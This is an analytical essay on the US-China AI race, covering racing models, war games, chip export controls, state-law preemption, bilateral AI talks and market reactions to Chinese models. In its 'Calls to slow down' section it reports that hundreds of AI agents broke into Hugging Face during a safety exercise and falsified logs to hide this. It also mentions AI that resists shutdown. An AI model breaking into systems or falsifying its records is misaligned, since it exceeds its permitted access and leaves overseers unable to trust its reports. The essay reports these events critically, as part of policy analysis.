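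*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) gives several reasons why AI might make the problem worse than missiles did. Missiles are fairly easy to count, but measurements of what an AI system can do are imprecise and often wrong, so two governments may disagree about who is ahead, and each might enter a confrontation expecting to win. If AI could improve itself very quickly, a government might also fear that a small lead would soon become overwhelming.

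At worst, a government might attack before its rival finished developing AGI. Some analysts worry that a superintelligence could find an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or build a near-perfect missile defence, removing the threat of nuclear retaliation. The political scientist James Fearon replies that countermeasures could defeat such efforts. Rendall and colleagues point out that even an unjustified fear of a first strike could make governments quick to act in a crisis. They think an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war.

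They also give good reasons to doubt that anyone would attack. Policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, a cyberattack might not stop a large programme, and bombing a nuclear-armed country's data centres to prevent apparently harmless research would be extraordinarily reckless. Experts at a University of Pennsylvania workshop, summarised by Perry World House, generally agreed that pre-emptive strikes on data centres were unlikely. They were more concerned about cyberattacks and other sabotage short of war, and thought AI was unlikely to undermine nuclear deterrence.

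A milder version of the dilemma is easier to believe. Rendall and colleagues argue that China doesn't yet seem bent on racing to superintelligence, but may feel compelled to if the idea of a race takes hold. They quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion that the story of a Chinese race for superintelligence "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". If he is right, American fears that China is racing could lead it to start. However, it is hard to separate the effect of talk about a race from the effect of the chip controls.

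### Whether racing defeats its own purpose

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) accepts the usual assumptions behind the case for a race: the first country to build a superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and governments understand this and care most about their own survival. It argues that if these assumptions are true, racing is extremely dangerous.

The first danger is war. A rival that expected to lose its nuclear deterrent would have a strong reason to interfere before the project was finished. It might steal the technology, in which case the leader would have paid for its rival's progress. If security was too good for that, it might attack. The leader could avoid this risk only in three situations:

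- **The rival doesn't understand what superintelligence could do.** But then it isn't racing, and there is no need to race against it.
- **The project stays secret.** This would be hard, because the data centres, energy use and staff movements would give it away.
- **The rival thinks it has a good chance of winning.** The race must then be very close, so the leader would have no time to spare for safety.

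The second danger is losing control of the system. The assumption that the first country to build superintelligence would gain a decisive advantage requires AI to improve very rapidly, because if it improved gradually, other countries could keep up or intervene. Such rapid improvement would leave researchers little time to check whether their methods of control still worked. The third danger is that the few people in charge of a system able to defeat foreign armies could also dominate their own country, so an American victory might destroy the democracy it was supposed to protect.

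From this, Katzke and Futerman conclude that superintelligence is a "trust dilemma". Suppose the choices have these values for one country, and the same for its rival:

| | The rival holds back | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 10 | 0 |
| Race | 2 | 1 |

Each country prefers to hold back if the other does and to race if the other races, so its choice depends on how likely it thinks the other is to hold back. With these values, holding back is better if it puts that probability above about 11%. Even imperfect inspections could provide that much confidence.

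The conclusion depends heavily on the value of 2 given to racing alone. If it were 9, a country would need to be more than 50% sure that its rival would hold back. If it were 12, the country would do better by racing whatever the rival did, which is a prisoner's dilemma, so trust wouldn't help. Someone who thinks that engineers can control a superintelligence, and that its owner could then safely disarm every enemy, will give racing alone a high value. Katzke and Futerman give it a low one because of the three dangers. Most of the dispute is therefore about how bad an uncontested victory would be, which game theory can't settle.

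They also give an example in which a government would race despite knowing the danger. The government thinks that building superintelligence carries a 10% chance of losing control. It also thinks that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence, which it considers just as bad as losing control, so it builds. But if inspectors convinced it that China's chance was only 5%, it would do better to hold back, even though its own technology would be no safer.

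The strongest reply is that a side that holds back only gives its rival the lead. In the earlier two-team example, a leader that is 1 point ahead can take full precautions, but if it pauses until its lead is 0.3, its safety level drops to 30%. Giving up a lead could therefore make the rest of the race more dangerous. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a similar argument in 2024. He wrote that a healthy lead would let the United States "cash in" part of it to get safety right, and then negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength.

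Rendall and colleagues answer that this plan would work only if China refrained from attacking while America pulled ahead, and then either accepted American terms or was defeated without unacceptable losses. The American government would also have to want to use its lead for safety, and they see little sign that the Trump administration does. The last point is a good one, because a lead makes nobody safer if the country that holds it doesn't slow down. Companies do sometimes give up time for safety, as OpenAI did when it cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, but that doesn't show what a government would do in the last months before superintelligence.

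The reply is also weaker if the rival isn't racing. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) defines racing as acting mainly to reach AGI faster than others, and lists four assumptions behind the case for it. One is that somebody else is racing or soon will be. Current evidence on Beijing's intentions doesn't establish this, although some Chinese companies clearly want to build AGI. If Chinese developers learn as much from American models as ChinaTalk suspects, an American pause would slow them too.

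However, the reply does work against a pause that America undertakes alone with no way to check what China is doing. Katzke and Futerman instead propose an agreement that each side can verify. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

It is uncertain whether anyone could verify such an agreement. Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project would be easy to tell apart from civilian AI. That seems optimistic, because companies already train their best commercial models in enormous data centres, so a superintelligence project might look from outside like work on another commercial model. Katzke and Futerman admit that verification would become harder if developers could spread training over many sites or needed much less compute. Rendall and colleagues expect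 that better algorithms will eventually make superintelligence possible on widely available hardware.

### How well the assumptions fit

| Assumption | Who makes it | Fit with the present case |
|---|---|---|
| Skipping precautions saves time | Armstrong and colleagues, Emery-Xu and colleagues | Plausible, but the amount is unknown |
| One winner ends the race | Armstrong and colleagues, Emery-Xu and colleagues | Poor so far, since rivals match new models within months |
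| Only the winner can cause a disaster | Armstrong and colleagues | Poor, since any developer could release a dangerous system |
| A rival's progress doesn't depend on the leader's | Armstrong and colleagues, Emery-Xu and colleagues | Poor, because of distillation and published research |
| There are two players | Emery-Xu and colleagues, Katzke and Futerman | Better for governments than for companies |
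| Superintelligence would overcome nuclear deterrence | Katzke and Futerman | Disputed |
| Governments understand the stakes and act rationally | Katzke and Futerman | Doubtful |

The fourth assumption may be the most misleading one for the United States and China. A better American AI model also gives Chinese developers something better to copy, so when the United States speeds up, part of the benefit goes to both sides. In the two-team model, by contrast, a leader that speeds up leaves its rival further behind.

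The models' information conditions don't exactly match reality either. Anyone can see how released AI systems perform, but not what a company is testing internally, so each developer knows its own position well and its rivals' positions a few months late. The AGI race is therefore somewhere between the private and public versions of the models. If AI research sped up a lot, that delay would hide much more progress, and the race would become more like the private version.

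Beijing's reluctance to buy Nvidia's H200 chips is evidence against the last assumption and against the idea that China is rushing to build AGI. Rendall and colleagues similarly argue that Washington would hardly have loosened its controls on those chips if it had consistently been trying to win a race. Neither government seems to believe in the race as firmly as the players in the models do.

### A survey experiment on an arms race with China

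Opinion polls can show that people who worry about China also want American leadership, but they can't show that the worry is the cause. An experiment can test this by giving randomly chosen groups different information and comparing their answers.

Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe ran an experiment in a June 2018 survey of 2,000 American adults, published in 2019 as *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends*. Some respondents read nothing about an AI arms race between the United States and China. Others read a nationalist message, a warning that a race could increase the risk of war, or an appeal to common humanity. Everyone then said how far they agreed with two policies. One was to invest more in military AI so that America wouldn't fall behind China, even if this made the arms race worse. The other was to work hard with China to avoid the dangers of an arms race, even if America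 had to give up some advantages.

On average, people weakly agreed with both military investment and cooperation with China, and their two answers were almost uncorrelated. Many Americans apparently saw no contradiction between competing with China and cooperating with it. Those who had read about the dangers of an arms race agreed more with cooperation than with military investment. This suggests that people can accept that a race exists and still want to avoid it, and that how the race is described affects which response people prefer.

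Both policy questions mentioned an AI arms race, even for people who had read nothing beforehand, so the experiment can't show how people would answer if nobody mentioned one. It also took place more than four years before ChatGPT, when few respondents can have had firm opinions about AI, and people without firm opinions may be easier to sway. Researchers could test the formal models more closely by telling one group that America is far ahead and another that China is only months behind, then asking both whether companies should slow down for safety.

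### War games

*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Ross Gruetzemacher and colleagues, 2024) describes what facilitators observed in 43 games of Intelligence Rising, held over four years. In this war game, teams act as governments and technology companies and react to each other as AI becomes steadily more powerful. Races tended to make the simulated world less stable. Players often reached international agreements, but these were fragile.

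Katzke and Futerman cite these games to support their fear of war, because countries that had fallen behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict. The facilitators' explanation resembles the security dilemma. They argue that without an earlier treaty protecting other states' independence, a country that is behind could see the leader's deployment of radically transformative AI as a threat to its existence, and "will likely feel justified in launching" attacks.

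Experts at the Pennsylvania workshop, by contrast, thought strikes on data centres were unlikely. One possible reason for the difference is that players discover pressures that people overlook in a calm discussion. Another is that war is much easier to start in a game, where a player loses nothing if an attack goes badly and may want to see what happens.

The rules also determine much of what happens in the games. If the designers make transformative AI powerful enough to threaten every other country, players can sensibly act on that threat, but their behaviour is not evidence that real AI would be so powerful. People who volunteer to spend a day on an AI race may also take the idea more seriously than most officials do. The 43 games are not independent tests either, because they have similar rules and a flaw in the design would affect them all.

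RAND's exercises on how Washington should respond to an AGI come closer to isolating the effect of belief, since players who believed in a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response. But those players already held the belief when they arrived, and they may have been more hawkish to begin with, which could explain both the belief and the response. To separate the effect of the belief from that of hawkishness, the organisers would have to run the same scenario many times and randomly choose which teams to tell that being first would be decisive.

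## How belief in a race affects government policy

American officials have used the race with China to defend opposite policies, including restricting and allowing sales of advanced chips to China. Belief in the race was probably a real cause of the chip controls that the Biden administration introduced in 2022. It explains less about the decisions of 2025 and 2026, when lobbying, trade diplomacy and a spying scandal also affected what Washington did. Opponents of safety rules also cite the race, but they haven't persuaded Congress to override state AI laws. Belief in the race hasn't stopped Washington from opening talks with Beijing, though it limits what the talks can cover.

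Officials rarely reveal all their reasons, so the evidence that belief in a race affects policy is mostly circumstantial. If the belief caused a policy, it should have come before the policy and given officials a reason to choose it over the opposite one. A policy that changes when nothing about the race has changed, or that its supporters wanted anyway, probably has other causes.

### How the race argument spread in Washington

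Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces American fears of losing an AI race to 2017, when China's State Council published its plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. The defence contractor Booz Allen and CSIS, a Washington think tank, soon compared the contest to the space race in a sponsored magazine article. At a 2018 Senate hearing about the Cambridge Analytica scandal and Facebook's handling of user data, Mark Zuckerberg said that restricting American work on technologies such as facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors.

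The race argument then spread to military policy. In 2019 the US defence secretary, Mark Esper, cited China's ambitions when he asked technology companies to work with the armed forces. In 2021 the National Security Commission on AI, chaired by Eric Schmidt, recommended tighter export controls on chip-making equipment and a fivefold rise in the Pentagon's AI spending. The Pentagon's budget request for AI more than doubled, from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, but was still much less than the commission wanted.

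AGI became central to policy discussions only after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. According to Transformer, three ideas then became popular among policymakers: AGI was close, it would arrive suddenly, and whoever had it first would gain lasting dominance. Anyone who believes all three will see AI development as a race with a finish line rather than as ordinary technological competition.

The Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank associated with Schmidt, took this reasoning furthest. Its January 2025 memo to the president, *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)*, proposed several parallel "Manhattan-styled programs" to win an AGI competition with China. The government would build a large computing cluster on a military base near Washington and put a general in charge. A six-month steering committee would be modeled on the one that began America's work on radar and the atomic bomb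 in 1940. The National Security Council would prepare options to "destroy, disrupt, or delay" AGI systems that rivals had turned into weapons against the United States.

The memo's evidence that China was racing to AGI was thin. It named two Beijing research institutes as national programmes, but the city government had set up one of them, BIGAI, with support from ministries. It also cited Xi's wish for China to lead the world in AI by 2030, which is a much broader aim than building AGI. Its claim that the next level of AGI would arrive in 2025 relied on a blog post by Sam Altman, whose company was trying to build AGI. The memo acknowledged that American private investment in AI was almost nine times China's in 2023, but still concluded that China was better organised to pursue AGI and that Washington had to act at once.

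Six months later, the White House gave its AI plan the title *Winning the Race*.

### Who promoted the argument

The Transformer article draws on a forthcoming paper that its author wrote with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Shakeel Hashim and Coleman Snell. The paper traces how technology companies used the race to argue for military partnerships, lighter regulation and export controls. "Attach the word China to anything and you can get it done," Samm Sacks of the think tank New America said of Washington.

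Some executives who describe AI as a contest between countries have led companies with Pentagon contracts. Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI, which won a $249 million Defense Department contract in 2022. In January 2025, the day after attending Trump's inauguration, he took out a full-page newspaper advertisement with the message "America Must Win the AI War". Alex Karp, whose company Palantir won Pentagon contracts worth up to $10 billion, has said that either America will own AI or China and Russia will.

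These companies clearly had a motive, and they lobbied hard. The effect of their lobbying is less clear, because the Pentagon may have wanted their software anyway. Some of their claims were also misleading. Wang told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times more than the United States on AI, which is hard to reconcile with the ninefold American lead in private investment. He could have been right about government or military spending alone, but a congressman who took his figure to cover all AI spending would have wrongly concluded that China was spending more overall.

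The main reply is that the competition is real and that many people who warn about it are sincere, and Transformer accepts that some of them are. Jason Matheny, one of the people behind the 2022 chip controls, researched existential risk at Oxford before working for Schmidt's commission, so his concern about AI did not begin with a government contract. A government can also worry about a rival's AI without believing in AGI. In November 2026, according to The Straits Times, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that attackers were already using "dangerous" Chinese models and that the best defence was for American laboratories to keep their lead.

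This reply works well for competition in general, but it is weaker when applied to the claim that Beijing is racing to AGI, because people who sincerely believe that claim may be mistaken.

Transformer's main funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), also funded RAND and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), both of which the article lists among the organisations that shaped Biden's policy. The article discloses this awkward connection. If anything, its willingness to criticise projects with the same funder makes that part more believable, although Ó hÉigeartaigh had already publicly opposed the idea of a Chinese race to AGI.

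### Chip exports

In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips and the equipment for making them. The best evidence that belief in a race caused this is that the people behind the restrictions held that belief before they had the power to act on it, and it clearly supported the policy they chose. Transformer cites a WIRED investigation that traced the key work to a few people who had overlapped at CSET and the White House science office, including Matheny, Tarun Chhabra and Ben Buchanan. The 2021 commission, where Matheny worked, had already called for tighter controls.

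However, the Biden administration may not have believed in 2022 that it was in a race to AGI. The controls came out a month before ChatGPT, and Transformer dates much of the administration's concern with AGI to the period afterwards. Fear of China's military and technological power could have been enough to lead to the first controls. By January 2025 the link to AI was much stronger. Axios reporters who had spoken to Biden's senior officials wrote that every move "was calculated to keep China from beating us to the AI punch". But those officials were about to leave office and had reason to present their record as a coherent strategy.

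In a 2024 essay, Dario Amodei of Anthropic gave chip restrictions a more ambitious purpose. He described an "entente strategy", credited to a RAND draft, in which allied countries would expand their AI quickly while keeping key chips from their rivals. Authoritarian countries could then share the economic benefits if they became liberal democracies, or face a superior AI-equipped military if they refused. The plan needs a long lead, so even a small sale of chips to a rival looks risky.

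Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang also believes the US is in an AI race with China, but he supports selling chips to China because he thinks that restrictions help Huawei and that America wins when the world builds its AI on American technology.

In December 2025 the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) points to months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who had built a close relationship with Trump. By 11 May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba. Both companies are now on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies.

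No approved chips had shipped by that date, and Nvidia has since said it halted H200 shipments to China. But the approved chips could have filled several very large clusters, even allowing for the H200's age, since OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 chips. An official who expected compute to decide the race within a few years would be unlikely to have approved that many, while one who accepted Huang's argument might have. Since belief in a race can justify both banning the chips and licensing 880,000 of them, it can't by itself explain why the government moved from one towards the other.

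American policy changed in the autumn of 2026 even though the race itself changed little. On 29 October The New York Times reported that American intelligence officials considered a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company and major Nvidia customer, to be a Chinese intelligence asset with a close relationship to Huang. China's foreign ministry called the spying accusations groundless. On 16 November the Commerce Department issued a rule against renting restricted chips to Chinese companies abroad, and a week later it put Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies on its trade blacklist.

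The scandal probably affected the timing of the move more than the idea behind it. The House had already passed a bill to close the same loophole, and Commerce had begun investigating Megaspeed in 2024, according to ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026). Bessent had complained that Commerce was late to restrict Megaspeed. Trump suggested that his commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, might have held back to avoid a "blow up" in relations with Beijing. If Trump was right, the government had put its trade truce ahead of the AI race until the scandal made further delay embarrassing.

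Under the rule, a supplier needs a licence if it knows that a data centre anywhere in the world will provide more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", or roughly 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026). The 300 servers that Chinese engineers once planned to rent in Malaysia would probably have exceeded this limit. Linked data centres count together, so a customer can't avoid the limit by renting a little from each. The rule can also cover chips already installed if their owner starts renting them to Chinese companies.

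The same document formally cancelled the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which had sorted countries into tiers. Commerce issued the new rule, but the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote it, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The new rule was therefore also a victory for one side in a dispute within the administration, whose members all say they want America to stay ahead.

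**Effects on other countries.** The rule requires licences for chip shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the US government sees a high risk that chips will be diverted. Recipients with American headquarters are exempt if they report monthly, so a Malaysian company may need a licence for chips that an American company in Malaysia can import without one. Some senators also want to compel allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to match American restrictions on sales to Chinese chipmakers. That would make Dutch and Japanese export policy depend more on Congress's view of the race than on the views of their own officials.

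China has to decide how far to retaliate. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, said in NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* that Beijing needed to stop a "spiral of additional export controls" without imposing new limits on rare earths, which would wreck the truce. China's suspension of its ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was due to expire in late November. These are the conditions for a security dilemma, although Xi and Trump have so far tried to contain it.

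Congress may remove some of the president's discretion. Lawmakers from both parties are trying to attach chip restrictions to the annual defence bill, including an updated AI OVERWATCH Act, which would permanently bar China from buying the most advanced chips or using them remotely. The Republican speaker, Mike Johnson, and the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, both support adding restrictions. Lau and colleagues report that Huang's return as chief executive, after Trump personally lobbied Nvidia's board, added momentum to the effort.

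### Safety rules and state laws

Some opponents of AI regulation argue that safety rules would slow American companies while Chinese ones carried on. The investor Marc Andreessen made this argument in an essay that called Chinese dominance "the single greatest risk of AI". According to Transformer, Biden's officials had cited the race as a reason to contain China, but after Trump took office it became a reason for deregulation at home.

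The argument assumes that China has no comparable rules, but Baidu had to wait months for regulators before it could offer its chatbot to the public. A stronger version would identify particular American rules that delay developers more than China's rules do, and show that the difference is large compared with a lead of about half a year. A duty to report accidents, for example, seems unlikely to delay developers by anything close to six months.

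Much of the recent dispute is about whether federal law should override, or "preempt", state AI laws. Two Broadband Breakfast articles, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) and *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), describe most of the attempts to do this. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) covers another.

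| Date | Attempt | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | A ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, in a budget bill | The Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1 |
| December 2025 | Executive Order 14365 | It created a Justice Department task force to challenge state laws and withheld some broadband money from states with "onerous" ones |
| March 2026 | A White House framework for a "minimally burdensome national standard" | It was a proposal to Congress, with no legal force |
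| June 2026 | A bipartisan House draft with three years of preemption | A safety group said that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI |
| July 2026 | A Federal Trade Commission statement that some state laws conflict with federal rules | The commission asked for comments, and privacy campaigners denied that it had the authority |
| July 2026 | The FRONTIER Act, a House bill on the largest models | In November one of its two authors proposed letting stronger state laws survive |

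The 99–1 vote against the moratorium is hard to explain if most senators believed that state laws could make America lose the race. Some may have objected only to the moratorium's length, but very few can have thought the danger urgent enough to justify it.

Industry groups also had reasons unrelated to China for opposing state AI laws. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. Based on its own assumptions, it estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, mostly from extra tax revenue if companies adopt AI faster. Its president praised the White House framework for stressing American leadership in AI, but companies would want one set of rules instead of 50 even if China had no AI industry. For these groups, the race looks more like an additional argument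 than the source of their position.

Supporters of regulation have also started to use the language of leadership. A new cross-party caucus in the House wants to limit AI's dangers "without sacrificing American leadership", according to Lau and colleagues. The FRONTIER Act, from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, would require incident reports and independent audits from developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations. It would also allow the commerce secretary to suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Trahan's newer version would let states go further, and Obernolte has not yet agreed to it.

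Domestic politics may now affect US AI policy more than the race does. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026. In one exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Voters also passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres, which suggests that many were thinking about projects planned near them.

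### Calls to slow down

Pressure for stricter rules grew in the summer and autumn of 2026, partly because AI agents had broken into real computer systems. Reuters reported that in one case, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and falsified logs to hide what they had done.

In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would bar the release of superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a federal agency existed to protect the public. The bill's criteria for superintelligence include the ability to speed up AI research, to enter secured systems without permission, and to keep running when a person tries to shut it down. The Hugging Face agents had already done something close to unauthorized entry, so the ban could affect systems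 far less capable than what most researchers call superintelligence.

Some people in the industry also sounded alarmed. Alexandr Wang, who now leads AI at Meta, published an essay called "Superintelligence is Arriving" on 22 November, less than two years after his advertisement about winning the AI war. He wrote that it was hard to imagine humans keeping control of a system a thousand times more capable than themselves, and that researchers would have to depart from the "default path", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Representative Yassamin Ansari shared the essay and called for an urgent pause, which Wang had not done in the essay. He may still think America must win, while fearing what both it and its rival are building.

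An obvious objection to an American pause is that Congress can't make Chinese laboratories pause too. Trump made a similar argument in September, when he said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). In Shenzhen two months later, he opposed "any form of globalist regulation", called the technology "almost completely good", and said that rules could destroy its potential. These reasons don't depend on competition with China, so the race is probably only part of why he resists new rules. Supporters of a pause might have to persuade him both that AI is dangerous and that China would pause too.

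### The talks with Beijing

Trump did agree to talk to China about AI, and the two governments held their first discussion of it in September 2026 as part of trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). During Xi's visit to Washington later that month, they agreed to continue the talks and to create a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official statements, which are almost identical except that the American one uses the term "super intelligence". They describe an exchange of views on "risks and benefits" but don't commit anyone to slowing down.

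Bessent said in a speech on 10 November that the talks should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He said he expected the two sides to share their methods for testing advanced models before release, but warned Americans to have no illusions about the differences between the two countries.

An incident channel is harder to set up than a telephone line. Paul Triolo of the advisory firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge described the steps in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. Each government would first have to require its companies to report serious incidents. The two would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one warns the other, and would probably need technical staff to handle the reports. A likely reason for a warning would be an AI agent that broke into websites in the other country.

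Triolo's first step links the talks to the dispute over regulation. Congress has not passed the FRONTIER Act, which would create a federal duty to report such incidents. If American leaders reject reporting rules to stay ahead of China, they will have less to tell China when an American system goes wrong.

Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards they had agreed that humans must be involved in any major military operation, but no written statement from the meeting included this. Trump told NBC that both leaders wanted at least minimal safeguards. Asked what those were, he said they hadn't gone into definitions, according to the Romanian outlet Realitatea (*Trump a dezvăluit ce a discutat cu Xi Jinping între patru ochi*, "Trump reveals what he discussed with Xi Jinping in private"). Neither army has much reason to change its plans because of a promise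 that is unwritten and lacks definitions.

Taiwan's United Daily News reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* ("China–US AI dialogue gets under way") that the governments had scheduled the next round of the dialogue for 27 November. It isn't clear whether that round took place or produced anything.

Belief in a race has not prevented cooperation, but it does seem to keep the cooperation narrow. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the modest results of September may be close to the most the relationship can support. He thinks America is ahead, but China is near enough to believe it can catch up, so neither wants to give anything away. He still thinks talks could help both governments understand the risks. Bessent says that keeping humans in charge of military operations has "nothing to do with competition", which may be why the leaders could agree on it so easily.

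### Taking the contest seriously without assuming a finish line

CNAS published its recommendations in August 2026, a month before the Washington summit. It takes competition with China seriously and expects the push towards AGI to shape that competition for decades. But it wants policymakers to manage the tension between rivalry and coordination instead of trying to end it, and it rejects both "unmanaged competition" and "unrealistic cooperation".

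CNAS identifies five ways in which AGI could shift power between the United States and China: economic growth, influence over information, new military capabilities, loss of control over AI, and political effects at home and abroad. Two of these could easily hurt the country that develops AGI first. An American AGI that escaped control or put millions of people out of work might weaken the United States even if China had no AGI.

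Several of the recommendations would strengthen the American side. They call for Washington to keep its technology and resources from helping China's AI development, which is hard to reconcile with approving hundreds of thousands of chips for Chinese companies. They also call for it to limit the spread of authoritarian digital infrastructure, and to offer other countries AGI that is compatible with democracy without unnecessarily restricting their choices. The November chip rule may conflict with that last aim, at least from Malaysia's point of view.

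Other recommendations would help if the race turned out differently from what officials expect. CNAS recommends that Washington balance short-term and long-term AI investments, so that its plans don't depend entirely on AGI arriving soon. It also recommends diplomatic channels to discuss AGI with allies and China, and programmes to soften AGI's effects on society.

The most useful proposal may be a technically sophisticated system for tracking the inputs to AGI and the abilities of frontier models. With good measurements, officials would be more likely to notice a Chinese crash programme to build AGI, and less likely to mistake a data-centre subsidy for one. Companies would also find it harder to win contracts or escape rules just by citing competition with China.

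CNAS's advice to rehearse intervening against a Chinese AGI project and to prepare to steal the result is harder to reconcile with the diplomacy it recommends. A government could reasonably make both preparations and still negotiate, as rivals did during the Cold War. But Chinese officials can read these recommendations too, and may conclude that they need to hurry.

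## How belief in a race affects investment

Belief in a race between America and China seems to explain only a small part of private investment in AI. Expected revenue and competition between companies explain most of it. Belief in a race matters more for public funding, permission to build, and rules about who may invest in whom. The stock market reaction in January 2025 was an early test, after a cheap Chinese model changed expectations within days. Investors sold Nvidia heavily, but Meta, which competes directly with Chinese AI developers, gained value.

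### DeepSeek's R1 and what it cost

DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight reasoning model, on 20 January 2025. Reasoning models work through a problem in steps before answering, and R1 roughly matched OpenAI's o1 in mathematics and science. Its price was surprisingly low. DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million tokens of output, while OpenAI charged $60 for o1-preview (Taboga, 2026, *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*).

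Investors also noticed a training cost of about $5.6 million, which was for V3, the earlier model from which DeepSeek built R1. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) calculates this cost from 2.788 million hours of use on Nvidia's H800 chips, at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. The figure covers only the chips for the final training run, so it excludes salaries and earlier research and experiments. It also excludes the reinforcement learning that produced R1, which a later peer-reviewed account put at about $294,000.

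Even with that added, the total was far below Stanford's estimates of $79 million for GPT-4 and $170 million for Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model. The saving was impressive if DeepSeek's figures were right, but they were mostly self-reported and some analysts doubted them. The $6 million also didn't include the cost of building a company that could make R1.

DeepSeek published V3's cost figure in December and released R1 in January. Share prices fell a month after the cost figure came out, after usage data and outside analyses of R1 had circulated and DeepSeek's app had topped Apple's American download chart. Investors were reacting partly to old information that they had only just started to take seriously.

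### What the fall in share prices showed

Nvidia's shares fell 17% on 27 January 2025, wiping nearly $600 billion off its market value (Mercer, Spillard and Martin, *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI*, 2025).

A share price depends on the profits that investors expect, and many different changes in belief can produce the same fall. Investors might all have cut their forecasts of Nvidia's future profits by 17%. Or they might have gone from seeing no chance that those profits would halve to seeing a 34% chance. Neither belief is about which country will build AGI. It is more informative to compare which companies lost value, and Taboga does this for R1 and for Moonshot's Kimi K3:

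| Company or index | R1, 24–27 January 2025 | Kimi K3, 15–17 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Alphabet (Google) | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| Microsoft | −2.1% | −0.5% |
| Amazon | +0.2% | −3.0% |
| Meta | +1.9% | −5.2% |
| Alibaba | +2.9% | −0.7% |
| Zhipu | Not yet listed | −35.1% |
| MiniMax | Not yet listed | −17.1% |
| Nasdaq 100 index | −3.0% | −3.1% |

Share prices in January 2025 fit doubts about demand for chips better than a fear that America was losing its lead. If investors had mainly feared for America's lead, the American companies that develop AI models should have fallen along with Nvidia, but Alphabet and Microsoft fell only a little, Amazon hardly moved and Meta rose. If good models need fewer chips, Nvidia sells less and its customers save money. Vey-Sern Ling of the bank Union Bancaire Privée made this argument on the day Nvidia fell, in Fortune's *DeepSeek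 shakes up stocks as traders fear for U.S. tech leadership* (2025). As the headline shows, the fear about national leadership was in the news too.

*Open-source Generative AI and Firm Value* (Zhao, 2025) found that American firms with high exposure to generative AI gained 1.2% relative to firms with low exposure. This also suggests that investors expected cheaper AI. But it can't rule out a loss of faith in American leadership, since companies that use AI benefit from a good, cheap model whoever makes it.

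The reaction to Kimi K3 is better evidence that investors were not betting on countries. Some reports said the model had erased America's lead, which should have been good news for Chinese AI, yet Zhipu lost over a third of its value in two days. Taboga's explanation is that K3 was only moderately cheaper to use than the leading American models, so investors learned little from it about the cost of AI but did learn that there was another strong competitor. This was worst for companies that sell similar models and have few other businesses.

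Other events could also explain these price changes. Companies were reporting earnings in both periods. In July 2026, chip shares were already falling and the conflict between the United States and Iran was escalating. Taboga therefore doesn't claim that the two models caused the price changes.

### What companies did next

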